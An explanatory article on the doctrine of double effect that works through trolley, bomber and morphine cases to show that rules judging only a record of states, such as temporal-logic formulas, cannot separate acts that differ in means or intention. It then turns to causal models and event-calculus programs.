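# Telling apart behaviors with the same state sequence under the doctrine of double effect

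## The doctrine of double effect and what a record of states contains

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy for judging actions that do both good and harm. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of bringing about a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The doctrine comes from Catholic moral theology. People invoke it in arguments about bombing, pain relief and abortion, and some computer scientists have tried to write it as a rule that a machine could apply.

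Philosophers often explain the doctrine with two stories about a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where one workman is also trapped. She throws the switch, the trolley kills the one, and the five live. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five trapped workmen, but there is no side track. The bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. She pushes him over the railing, the trolley hits him and stops, and the five live.

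Both stories end with five people alive and one dead. If the five saved count +5, the one killed counts -1 and doing nothing counts 0, each act comes to +4. Yet many people judge the two acts differently, and the doctrine of double effect is meant to account for such differences. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) thought that the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she asked about the footbridge said pushing the man would be wrong. Not everyone agrees with these judgments, and Thomson herself later argued that the bystander may not throw the switch. Her 1985 explanation of the difference relied on rights, not on double effect.

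### The four conditions

Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), put the doctrine as four conditions. A person may perform an action that he foresees will have a good effect and a bad effect, provided that all four hold at the same time:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
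3. The bad effect is not the means that produces the good effect.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

It is convenient to call these the act, intention, means and proportion conditions. The switch passes all four on the usual reading. There is nothing wrong in itself with turning a trolley, the bystander wants the five to live and has no use for the workman's death, the turn is what saves them, and the gain outweighs the loss. On the footbridge the arithmetic is the same, but the collision with the man is what stops the trolley. That fails the means condition, and since the bystander is counting on the collision, it seems to fail the intention condition too. (Whether she is counting on his death, or only on his body being in the way, is the problem of closeness, which has a later section to itself.)

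The intention and means conditions overlap. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, explained that a person strictly intends both his ends and his means, including means that he regrets. So a harm that an agent knowingly uses as a means is also a harm that she intends. But an agent can also intend a harm that she doesn't use as a means. Suppose that the bystander at the switch hates the lone workman and turns the trolley to kill him. The means condition concerns how the effects of the action are connected, and it holds because the workman's death plays no part in saving the five. The intention condition fails because it concerns why the bystander acted, which was to kill the workman.

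Histories of the doctrine usually begin with Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. In *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article of his *Summa Theologica*, he argued that one act can have two effects of which the agent intends only one. A man may therefore lawfully defend his life even if his attacker dies, as long as he uses no more force than the defense requires. Scholars disagree about whether this is already the modern doctrine (Mangan argued that it is). An article in Health Care Ethics USA dates the explicit statement of the doctrine's conditions to the theologian Joannes Gury in 1850.

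Aquinas's limit on force suggests a further requirement that Mangan's list does not spell out. The agent must try to minimize the harm she foresees and consider less harmful alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the political theorist Michael Walzer with a convincing argument that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take on extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. A bystander who could have shouted a warning in time for the workman to jump clear, but did not bother, has done wrong even though the workman's death was a side effect and the net result was +4.

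The doctrine does not excuse a harm just because the agent foresaw it without intending it. In Foot's example, merchants sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous in order to make money, and gravediggers who are short of work hand out the same oil to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but Foot counted both groups as murderers, because earning a living is not nearly a good enough reason to poison people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine.

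The doctrine also does not forbid every harm that serves as a means. It allows a surgeon to amputate a leg to save a patient's life, even though the loss of the leg is intended. Any formal version therefore needs to specify which harms it covers. The harm in the two trolley stories is clearly one of them, because it is the killing of a person who has not agreed to die.

Mangan warned that the principle is "not an inflexible rule or mathematical formula", and admitted that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases. People who want a machine to apply the doctrine are trying to write something much closer to a formula, so they first need to know what information it must take as input.

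### States, labels and traces

One candidate is a record of what happened. Researchers who specify tasks for automated agents have a standard format for such records. A state describes the situation at one moment, and a label is a fact recorded as true or false in each state, such as "one person is dead". A trace is the sequence of recorded states that a behavior produces. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow logical instructions, uses this format. Its labeling function takes a state and returns the set of propositions true in it, and the trace lists those sets in order.

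With two labels and three moments, the trolley stories look like this.

| Moment | At the switch | On the footbridge | "The five are alive" | "One person is dead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trolley heads for the five | The trolley heads for the five | true | false |
| 1 | The bystander turns the trolley | The bystander pushes the man | true | false |
| 2 | The trolley hits the workman | The trolley hits the man and stops | true | true |

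Only the last two columns belong to the trace, and they are the same for both stories. This depends on the choice of labels. If the record also had a label for "the trolley is on the side track", the traces would differ, but only in track layout, which is not why anyone objects to the push. A fair test needs two behaviors that match on every label and still deserve opposite verdicts, like the pairs in the next section.

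A trace rule is a rule whose verdict depends only on the trace. Many trace rules are formulas of linear temporal logic, a language for statements about how facts change along a single sequence of moments. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Write d for the label "one person is dead". Then the formula

G ¬d

consists of the operator G ("always"), the sign ¬ ("not") and the label, and it means that in every state of the trace, d is false. In plain words, no one is ever killed, at least as far as this label goes. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) describes the general type, a safety property, as the requirement that something bad never happens.

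The formula is false of both trolley traces, because d is true at moment 2. It is true if the bystander does nothing and the five die, because d concerns only the one. To permit both acts, we can use the formula G a, where a means "the five are alive". This formula is true of both acts and false of doing nothing. No formula can permit the switch while forbidding the push, because their traces are identical.

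(The logic in its original form applies to sequences that never end. *Do It for HER* (2026) works with a version for finite traces, which suits a story that stops at moment 2. For a ban like G ¬d the choice hardly matters, because one bad state is enough to break it.)

A trace also contains much less than a policy, which is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) defines a policy as a function from the history so far, meaning every state and action up to now, to a probability for each action available next. A policy therefore covers histories that never come about. Foot compared the tram driver with a judge who has an innocent man executed to appease a mob that is threatening to kill five hostages. If the man on the narrow track found a foothold on the tunnel wall and survived, the driver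 would not leap off "and brain him with a crowbar," but if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to make sure he died in some other way. When the victim dies at the first attempt, the record in both cases is one dead and five alive, and it doesn't show what the driver or the judge would have done if he had survived.

### Causal models and interventions

Answering questions about what would have happened requires a different kind of description. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the technique to the biologist Sewall Wright's statistical work in the 1920s. *A Theory of Structural Determination* writes a model as a triple (U, V, E), where U is the set of variables whose values come from outside the model, V is the set whose values the model determines,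 and E is the set of equations.

Three variables are enough for the switch. Let A be 1 if the bystander throws the switch and 0 if she does not. Let D be 1 if the lone workman dies, and let L be 1 if the five live. A comes from outside, and the equations are

D = A  
L = A

If she throws the switch, A = 1, so D = 1 (the workman dies) and L = 1 (the five live). If she does not, all three variables are 0.

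An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes what follows from it. Intervening to set D to 0 replaces the equation D = A with D = 0 and leaves everything else unchanged. With A = 1, the second equation still gives L = 1, so the five live even if the trolley turns and the workman survives.

The intervention differs from searching past runs of the model for one in which the workman survived. In every such run A = 0, so D = 0 and the five died. Someone who had only the runs would see that the five survive exactly when the workman dies, and might conclude that they need him to die. The intervention breaks the link between A and D, so the five no longer appear to depend on his death. It also doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out. According to the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention in this sense is a causal process that comes from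 outside the system in the right way, and it has no essential connection with human action.

The footbridge case needs a different equation for L, because there the five live only if the trolley hits the man. Later sections use that difference to test whether a harm is a means to an end. One run of either model gives the same three values, A = 1, D = 1 and L = 1, so the equations are extra information that someone has to supply.

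### Which conditions a trace can settle

The task is to apply Mangan's four conditions to a behavior, starting from its trace and adding only what each condition requires.

A trace is most informative about proportion. Given the labels and the scores, anyone can count one dead and five alive. But the +5 for saving five people depends on what would have happened if the bystander had done nothing, which the trace doesn't show. The Catholic tradition also weighs how certain the bad effect was, according to the ethicist Peter Cataldo, whose list of considerations the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A trace contains the death but not its probability at the time of acting. It also lacks a list of the options, which is needed to judge whether a less harmful alternative existed and so whether the bystander met the duty to minimize harm.

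The act condition can be checked if the record includes actions as well as states and someone has listed the actions that are wrong in themselves. A push could then be told apart from the throw of a switch. Thomson held that shoving a person infringes his rights even when it does him no harm, but a rule against shoving doesn't remove the need to consider means in the footbridge case. In her variation, the man is leaning on a low handrail, and the bystander only has to wobble it to make him fall. Wobbling a handrail wrongs nobody if no harm comes of it, yet Thomson thought it as impermissible here as the shove, so the wrong lies in how it saves the five.

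A trace cannot settle whether the means condition is met, because it gives the order of events, and a harm can come before a benefit without producing it. A more elaborate logic of events does not necessarily help. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) builds on the event calculus, a logic that derives which facts hold at which times from the events that start and end them. The paper notes that the event calculus has no standard way to say that one effect is a means to another, so it had to add one.

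Intention is even harder to recover from a record of states. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes a double-effect model for a smart home that controls the lights during a fire. The model has a component for causal mechanisms, another for the value of the consequences, and a separate relation that lists the intended consequences of each action. The designers specify that relation; the program does not infer it from events. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) derives intention from the agent's subjective causal model, which represents what the agent believes about causes and effects, and those beliefs can be false. For example, a bystander might wrongly believe that the side track curves back toward the five, and throw the switch counting on the workman's body to stop the trolley. She intends the collision, although it does nothing for the five, and her trace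 is the same as that of a bystander who hoped the workman would get clear.

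## Building pairs with the same trace and showing that no trace rule separates them

Pairs of behaviors with the same trace and opposite verdicts are easy to find, but some prove much more than others, since two behaviors can match just because the record has very few labels. It helps to sort the pairs into three grades by how much the two behaviors share.

- In a grade one pair, the behaviors match on a short list of labels, and a few more labels would tell them apart.
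- In a grade two pair, the behaviors match in every fact that changes during the story. They differ in a fixed fact about the surroundings, which determines what stops the trolley.
- In a grade three pair, the behaviors match in their states and in what causes what. They differ only in what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Grade one: matching on a few labels

The switch and footbridge cases are a grade one pair. Their traces are equal if the record has only three labels, "five in danger", "five safe" and "one dead". A label for "someone is falling from the bridge" would separate them, so the pair proves only that these three labels are too few.

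Another weakness of the pair is that the two acts differ in several ways that might matter morally. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) put both cases to visitors to a website and listed three such differences. Pushing the man uses harm to him as a means, creates a new threat rather than redirecting an existing one as turning the trolley does, and involves physical contact. A rule that gets both cases right could be based on any of these.

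### Grade two: matching in everything that changes

Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote another pair, meant to differ only in whether the harm is a means. In one case, Ned is walking near the train tracks when he sees an out-of-control train heading for five men. He can use a nearby switch to send the train temporarily onto a side track. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, which describes a version by John Mikhail (one of Hauser's co-authors), explains that the side track loops back to the main one, so the five are safe only if something on the loop slows the train. In Ned's case, a heavy man is standing on the side track with his back turned. Hitting him would slow the train, giving the five time to get off the track.

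Oscar is in the same position, except that a heavy object is on the loop and the man is standing in front of it. The object would slow the train whether or not he was there.

If either of them throws the switch, one man dies, five live, and the score is +4. Both redirect an existing threat and neither touches anyone. But Ned needs the man to be on the loop, and Oscar would be better off if he weren't. On the usual reading, the doctrine forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's. (More of the website's visitors permitted Oscar's act than Ned's, but what the doctrine should say about loops is disputed. The looped track itself was Thomson's idea, according to *Medical ethics and the trolley Problem*.)

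The traces match exactly if the man leans against the object, so that the train hits both within one recorded moment, and if the labels cover only facts that change. The record then omits whether there is an object on the loop, because that doesn't change.

The distinction between a means and a byproduct is subtle. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* points out that an observer could see killing the man in front as part of Oscar's plan to use the object, and so part of his means. That reading seems strained, since the plan would work just as well if the man walked away.

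### Grade three: matching in states and causes

Philosophers often contrast a terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians, with a tactical bomber, who aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. If their targets differ, we could tell them apart by labeling the target. To get a grade three pair, we give both bombers the same target and the same bombs.

In *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, Gould builds such a pair from two mission planners. Both attack a military site knowing that some of the noncombatants around it will die. The "Strategic Bomber" wants to destroy the site. The "Terror Bomber" chooses the same site to kill the people near it, because he thinks terror will end the war sooner, and he regards the loss of the site as a bonus. Gould calls the two attacks "materially identical", but the doctrine forbids the Terror Bomber's attack and permits the Strategic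 Bomber's if the deaths are proportionate to the gain.

The bombs, the site and the people are the same in both raids, so the causal relations are too. The deaths may frighten the enemy into surrendering, whoever planned the raid, or they may have no effect on the war, in which case the Terror Bomber is mistaken. Either way, a test that depends only on what causes what must treat the two planners alike.

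In a pair of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two doctors each inject a terminally ill patient with the same large dose of morphine. One intends to hasten her death. The other intends to relieve her pain and foresees that the dose will hasten her death. The pair is a philosopher's stipulation and should not be read as a description of medical practice. The encyclopedia cites a broad consensus among specialists that opioids rarely depress breathing when doctors use them properly, and it calls the belief that pain relief hastens death a myth. The pair also requires that the patient not want to die sooner. If she does, an earlier death may benefit her, in which case the doctrine would not apply because there would be no harm.

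In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine a pair of self-driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can in normal driving, so its action violates the doctrine. The other has no such aim, and its action complies.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also stipulate that the two systems have the same utility function, so they score outcomes the same way. This is a little hard to believe, because a system that likes killing dogs would presumably give a dead dog a higher score. They argue that intentions are separate from scores because winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, who nevertheless don't intend to win it because they know it is out of reach. This example shows that a high score isn't sufficient for an intention, but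 not that two systems with equal scores and equal chances of success could have different intentions about dogs. Trace rules still can't separate the pair, though, because a trace doesn't contain the system's scores.

The table gives one trace for each pair. Each cell lists the labels that are true at that moment, and all others are false.

| Grade | Pair | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 |
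|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Switch and footbridge | five in danger | five in danger | five safe, one dead | five safe, one dead |
| Two | Ned and Oscar | five in danger | five in danger, train on loop | five in danger, train on loop, train slow, one dead | five safe, train slow, one dead |
| Three | The two bombers | site working | site working, bombs falling | civilians dead | civilians dead |
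| Three | The two doctors | patient in pain | patient in pain, morphine given | morphine given | morphine given, patient dead |
| Three | The two driving systems | person in danger | person in danger, car turning | person safe, dog dead | person safe, dog dead |

Some philosophers would deny that the grade three pairs deserve opposite verdicts. Gould quotes Henry Sidgwick, who thought it best to count every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable as part of what he intends. On that usage, both bombers intend the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection, from T. M. Scanlon among others, that an agent's intentions bear on how well he reasoned but not on whether his act was permissible. If either view is right, treating the two bombers alike is not a flaw in a trace rule. But both views amount to giving up the intention condition as Mangan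 meant it, so they don't help someone who wants a machine to apply that condition.

### Equal traces get equal verdicts

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) writes a trace as a₀ … aₙ, where aᵢ is the set of labels true at step i. Let τ(b) be the trace of a behavior b. A trace rule R gives this trace a verdict R(τ(b)), either "permit" or "forbid".

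Suppose that τ(b₁) = τ(b₂). A function has only one value for each input, so

R(τ(b₁)) = R(τ(b₂)).

If the doctrine permits b₁ and forbids b₂, then R is wrong about one of them, whatever R is. That is the whole proof.

To apply it to linear temporal logic, one has to check that the truth of a formula really does depend on nothing except the trace. Fahim and colleagues define truth at a position i of a trace with five clauses:

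- A label p is true at i if p is in the set aᵢ.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is not true at i.
- φ ∨ ψ ("or") is true at i if φ or ψ is true at i.
- X φ ("next") is true at i if there is a next position and φ is true there.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at i if ψ is true at i or at some later position j, and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

The abbreviation F φ ("eventually φ") means that φ is true now or at some later position, and G φ ("always φ") means that φ is true now and at every later position.

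Two equal traces agree on every label at every position, by the clause for labels. Each of the other clauses determines the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts at positions in the same trace, so by induction on the number of operators, the traces agree on every formula at every position. A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at position 0, so the same formulas are true of both traces.

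It may help to watch a plausible formula fail. Someone might try to capture "the death was the means" by the order of events, as in

F (d ∧ X s),

where d is "one dead", s is "five safe" and ∧ is "and". The formula means that at some moment the one is dead and at the next moment the five are safe. In the table, d is true at moment 2 and s is true at moment 3, so the formula is true of Ned's act. It is true of Oscar's act for the same reason. A longer formula wouldn't do any better.

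The proof applies to any rule that uses only the trace, not just to temporal logic formulas. It covers a neural network that takes the log as its input and a human judge who has only the log. A randomized trace rule also fails to separate the two acts, because it forbids both with the same probability. A stronger version of the proof requires the two traces to match only on the labels that the formula mentions. A company could therefore log ten thousand facts per second and still have a grade one problem if its rule used only three of them.

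### From single traces to policies

One trace is a small sample of how an agent behaves, so a rule might do better if it used every trace a policy can produce. *Folk Theorems on the Correspondence between State-Based and Event-Based Systems* (2010) calls two starting points trace equivalent if the paths from them have the same set of traces. In that case, even a rule that used every trace could not tell them apart.

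*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) describes two ways to judge a set of traces T. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and T satisfies it if every trace in T is acceptable, written T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of acceptable sets, and T satisfies it if T is one of them, written T ∈ H. Hyperproperties make it possible to compare traces with one another, as in "if there is a run in which the one dies, there is also a run in which nobody dies". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) covers HyperLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic that has variables for whole traces and so can express such comparisons. (The definitions in *A Temporal Logic of Security* are for infinite traces, but a story that ends can repeat its last state forever.)

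The same proof also works for sets of traces. If two policies produce the sets T₁ and T₂, and T₁ = T₂, then no trace property P separates them, because T₁ ⊆ P exactly when T₂ ⊆ P, and no hyperproperty H does either, because T₁ ∈ H exactly when T₂ ∈ H. A rule might also depend on how often each trace occurs. The two policies must produce the same traces with the same probabilities to ensure that no such rule separates them.

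But the condition T₁ = T₂ is now much more demanding, and grade two pairs may fail it. Suppose that the man on the loop sometimes hears the train and jumps clear. In Ned's case nothing then slows the train, and it comes round and kills the five. In Oscar's case it hits the object, and all six live. The two sets of outcomes are:

- Ned: "one dead, five safe" and "one alive, five dead"
- Oscar: "one dead, five safe" and "one alive, five safe"

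A rule that requires at least one run without a death would permit Oscar's policy and forbid Ned's. A large enough collection of runs can therefore partly substitute for a causal model, provided that the right thing happens to vary between runs. If the man never jumps, the two sets of runs are equal and the proof applies again. Even if he does jump, someone still has to know that his jumping made the difference, because a run without a death could also occur when the brakes recover, and Ned's set might contain such a run.

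Planners with different aims can also produce the same traces. Suppose the noncombatants sometimes leave the area before a raid. The Strategic Bomber attacks the site anyway, while the Terror Bomber looks for a target with people near it. This fits a definition by Alison Hills, quoted by Gould, in which an agent who intends a result chooses actions by whether they contribute to it and monitors whether she is succeeding. An observer who saw enough raids could tell the two policies apart. But if the area is never empty, both policies produce the same set of traces, even though the planners would have acted differently had it been empty.

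*A short introduction to process theory* (2016) describes a finer way to compare two systems than by their traces. Bisimulation equivalence requires the systems to match in the stages at which choices occur as well as in their traces. (The traces in that work are sequences of actions, but the idea is the same.) This comparison could distinguish a bystander who can still turn the train back at the last second from one who had to commit herself at the start, even if the same runs were possible for both. That helps in judging whether someone had a less harmful option, but it doesn't distinguish the two bombers if they have the same options at every stage.

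### What this costs a program that learns from examples

Few people would want to write a rule for the doctrine by hand, but temporal logic formulas can be inferred from examples. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) addressed how to infer such formulas from the behavior of agents in environments involving chance. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) described an agent that plans with moral and social norms in temporal logic and answers questions about them. We should therefore ask what a learner would do with a grade one, two or three pair in its training data.

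The usual set-up has a sample T of traces, which consists of a set P of positive examples (here, permitted acts) and a set N of negative ones (forbidden acts). Let V(φ, tr) be 1 if the formula φ is true of the trace tr and 0 if it is false. Fahim and colleagues give the standard loss function, which is the fraction of examples that the formula gets wrong:

ℓ(T, φ) = (1/|T|) · ( Σ over P of |V(φ, tr) − 1| + Σ over N of |V(φ, tr)| )

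Suppose that one trace appears 50 times as permitted and 50 times as forbidden. If φ is true of the trace, it misclassifies the 50 forbidden examples, and if φ is false of it, it misclassifies the 50 permitted ones. The loss is 50/100 in both cases, so every formula gets exactly 50 examples right.

If a trace appears 80 times as permitted and 20 times as forbidden, a formula that is true of it has a loss of 0.2 and a formula that is false of it has a loss of 0.8, so no formula gets more than 80 right. In general, if each trace x appears pₓ times as permitted and nₓ times as forbidden, the most any formula can get right is Σₓ max(pₓ, nₓ). Some formula reaches this limit on any finite sample, because one can describe each trace exactly and join the descriptions of the mostly permitted ones with "or". A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would not change the largest fraction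 that a formula can get right.

Real answers can be about as hard for a formula to fit as the 50/50 example. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, 89% of respondents thought it permissible to turn the train at the switch, and 11% thought it permissible to shove the man off the footbridge. If 100 answers to each question, at those rates, were stored under the same coarse trace, there would be 89 + 11 = 100 examples of "permitted" and 100 of "forbidden". No formula over that trace could agree with more than 100 of the 200 answers, while someone who knew which case each answer was about could agree with 178.

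A learner that tolerates errors may also give no sign that anything is wrong. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) defines the task as finding a formula that classifies at least 1 − κ of the sample correctly, where κ is the tolerance. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) presents two algorithms that also allow some misclassification. These methods are meant for samples that contain mistakes. On the 80/20 sample, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves no solution, but a tolerance of 0.2 admits the formula "true", which permits everything. The 20 forbidden acts then look like labeling errors, even though every label may be correct.

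Fahim and colleagues deal with a different kind of error, in which the recorded trace is inaccurate because a sensor failed or data went missing. Their method considers all traces that differ from the recorded one in at most k label values, and it requires a formula that is right about at least one such trace for each example. This makes things worse for the doctrine, because the sensors worked correctly but didn't measure the fact that mattered. With k = 1 and the 50/50 sample, the learner can keep the recorded trace for the permitted examples and treat the label "five in danger" as wrong at moment 0 for the forbidden ones. The one-label formula "five in danger" is then true of every permitted example and false of every forbidden one, so the loss is zero. But when applied to the recorded trace, the formula permits all 100 acts.

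### Whether a finer record would help

Recording one more label in the trace is enough to separate grade one pairs, because a formula can then permit the switch and forbid the push.

More labels make it possible for a learner to separate the cases, but the rule it learns may still not be the doctrine. A learner that has a label for physical contact could fit the pair perfectly with the rule "never kill anyone by touching them". That rule permits Ned's act, because he touches nobody. A rule against creating new threats could also fit the pair, and it would permit Ned's act too, because he only redirects an existing threat.

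For grade two, the record has to include the fixed layout of the track, or else what stopped the train. Let h be the label "there is a heavy object on the side track", not counting the man. It is true throughout Oscar's story and false throughout Ned's. Writing → for "if … then", the formula

F d → h

means that if the one ever dies, there is a heavy object on the side track. It permits Oscar's act and forbids Ned's, as the doctrine does. Unfortunately it also forbids the original switch, where the one dies and there is no object. The original side track doesn't loop back, so nothing needs to slow the trolley. One can repair the formula with a label r for "the side track rejoins the main one":

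(F d ∧ r) → h

The repaired formula gets all three cases right, but it fails if the heavy-looking object is an empty crate fixed loosely to the rails. The train would go straight through the crate, so the man's body is what slows the train, and the formula wrongly permits the act. Another label for the object's weight would fix this case, but a slope or a patch of oil would need yet another label. Each repair adds a fact about how this stretch of track works. The person making the repairs knows which fact to add because she already has a model of what stops trains, so it would be simpler to write down the model.

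A label for "the man's body stopped the train" avoids the chain of repairs, but it records a causal judgment that one can't read off a single state. To set the label, someone has to judge what slowed the train, perhaps from a high-speed recording that shows whether the train lost speed on hitting the man or an instant later on hitting the object.

For grade three, no amount of detail about the outside world is enough to tell the two raids apart. Even records of the position of every brick and bomb fragment would match, because the planners gave the same orders. Records that included the planners' brains, or a program's memory, would presumably differ somewhere, but someone would have to say which part amounts to an aim. Gould lists several open questions about intention, including whether it is purely a mental state and whether the criteria for it are matters of fact or ways of assigning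 responsibility.

Even a complete table of which labels are true in which runs would not determine what the planner intends. Suppose the houses are so close to the site that "site destroyed" and "civilians dead" become true at the same moment in every possible run. Replacing one label with the other in any formula would then give the same verdict on every trace. The same replacement fails in a description of what someone intends, because the Strategic Bomber can intend to destroy the site without intending to kill anyone, even if he knows that one never happens without the other. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues more generally that an agent can intend one thing without intending another that he knows to be equivalent to it.

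The remaining option is to add a label m to the trace for "killed as a means". The formula G ¬m then forbids Ned's act and permits Oscar's, and it is right in every case where the label is right. But whoever sets the label has already applied the means condition, so any dispute about the case becomes a dispute about the label. This can be a reasonable way to divide the work if some other method computes m and temporal logic handles the rest of the rule.

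Taking the labels from people's impressions is riskier. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. A person who says that this agent intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who turned the trolley to save five people did not, may be letting a moral judgment decide the description. A learner trained on such labels would learn to predict disapproval.

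### What each grade requires

Grade one pairs require better labels. Someone has to choose these labels with the doctrine in mind, because a label that separates one pair can easily depend on contact or the layout of the track instead of on whether a person is used.

Grade two pairs require a model of causes. Ned's and Oscar's cases can have the same variables with the same values but differ in the equations that connect the man being hit to the train slowing down. A designer can supply those equations without knowing anything about Ned or Oscar themselves.

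Telling grade three pairs apart requires knowing the agent's aim. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call a system a black box if an observer sees only what it perceives and what it does, and they think it impossible to verify that such a system complies with the doctrine. Their gray box requirement is that an observer can, at a minimum, establish at any time what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. The observer could ask the system, but would then depend on an honest answer. Formal definitions of intention offer another way, but they also require facts about the agent. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) starts from whether the agent would still have acted if the act could not have affected the outcome.

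## Testing for means in the event calculus

Ned's and Oscar's traces are the same, so a program can reach different verdicts on the two men only if it has a description of what causes what. One language for writing such descriptions is the event calculus, which Bob Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Two groups of researchers later used it to apply the doctrine of double effect to the trolley cases. Both programs permit the switch and forbid the push, but they define a means quite differently, and neither definition works well when the cases change slightly.

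### How the event calculus derives facts

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, use a simple version in which time moves in whole steps. Whoever writes the model lists the fluents (facts that can change over time) that are true at moment 0, the effects of each event, and the preconditions of each event, which are the fluents that must be true for it to occur. General rules then work out every later moment. The two most important are

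Holds(P, T+1) ← Initiates(E, P, T)

Holds(P, T+1) ← Holds(P, T), not Clipped(P, T), not NonInertial(P)

where the arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". By the first rule, a fluent P is true at the next moment if some event E starts it now. By the second, P stays true unless an event ends it, or "clips" it. So nobody has to write down at every moment that the five are still alive. The exception is a non-inertial fluent, which lasts for only one moment. The train's position is non-inertial because the train is moving.

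In these rules, "not" means "the program cannot derive that". This makes the logic nonmonotonic, meaning a new fact can overturn an old conclusion. For example, a workman is alive at moment 5 by default, but not if someone adds a crash at moment 4.

Some events are actions, which occur only if the agent performs them. Others are automatic and occur as soon as their preconditions hold. The trolley model has two actions, "switch" and "push", and two automatic events, "run" and "crash". Run moves the train to the next section of track. Crash occurs when the train and a group of people are on the same section, and it kills the group and removes the train. Crash has priority over run, so a train that hits someone goes no further.

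At moment 0 the train is on section 0 of the main track, the five are on section 4, a lone workman is on section 3 of the side track, and another man is on the bridge. Pushing him drops him onto section 2 of the main track. The rules then give these histories.

| Moment | No action | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | train on main 0 | train on main 0 | train on main 0 |
| 1 | train on main 1 | train on side 0 | train on main 1 |
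| 2 | train on main 2 | train on side 1 | train on main 2, crash with the man |
| 3 | train on main 3 | train on side 2 | man dead |
| 4 | train on main 4, crash with the five | train on side 3, crash with the workman | man dead |
| 5 | five dead | workman dead, five alive | man dead, five alive |

(The table tidies up one oddity. In the list of derived facts that Berreby and colleagues print for the switch, "run" and "switch" both occur at moment 0, so at moment 1 the train is on the side track and also on section 1 of the main track. The extra train is gone by moment 2. It does no damage here, but a person standing on section 1 would meet the preconditions for a crash with a train that had already turned off.)

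### Keeping the ethics out of the model

Berreby and colleagues deliberately left right and wrong out of this model. They were reacting to an earlier program in Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, which covered six trolley cases, including the switch, the footbridge, Ned's and Oscar's. For each case, the program works out the consequences of every available decision, rules out any that involve an intentional killing, and then selects the remaining decision that leaves the fewest people dead. Its verdicts matched most people's in all six cases.

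The weak point is how the program finds out that a killing is intentional. Its description of the switch case contains the rule

end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← turn_side, kill(N)

which means that if the trolley turns and N people die, the outcome is that the men are saved with N killings that are not intentional. The programmers decided that "ni_kill" belonged there instead of "i_kill". Berreby and colleagues objected that this builds the moral answer into the description of the situation. It also means that each new case needs its own program, and that the link between an action and its results is something the programmer asserts and the program never infers.

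That is a fair objection to the switch case but a bit harsh on the other five. There, Pereira and Saptawijaya use the same pair of rules each time: the killing is intentional if the thing that stops or slows the train is human, and not intentional if the thing is inanimate. This is a crude test for means, and it gets Ned and Oscar right without anybody labeling either man's act. But it works only for trains and the things that stop them. The switch needed a separate rule because nothing has to stop the trolley there. (By changing only the definition of an intentional killing, they also applied the doctrine of triple effect, a more permissive relative that comes up in a later section.)

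### Tracing causes and preventions

To replace the hand-written labels, Berreby and colleagues define what it is for one thing to be a consequence of another. A fluent is a consequence of an event that brought it about:

Consequence(E, F) ← Effect(E, F), Occurs(E, T), Holds(F, T+1)

An event, in turn, is a consequence of the fluents that allowed it to occur:

Consequence(F, E) ← Precondition(F, E), Holds(F, T), Occurs(E, T)

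Another rule joins these links into chains. The push puts the man on section 2, and his being there is a precondition of the crash, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

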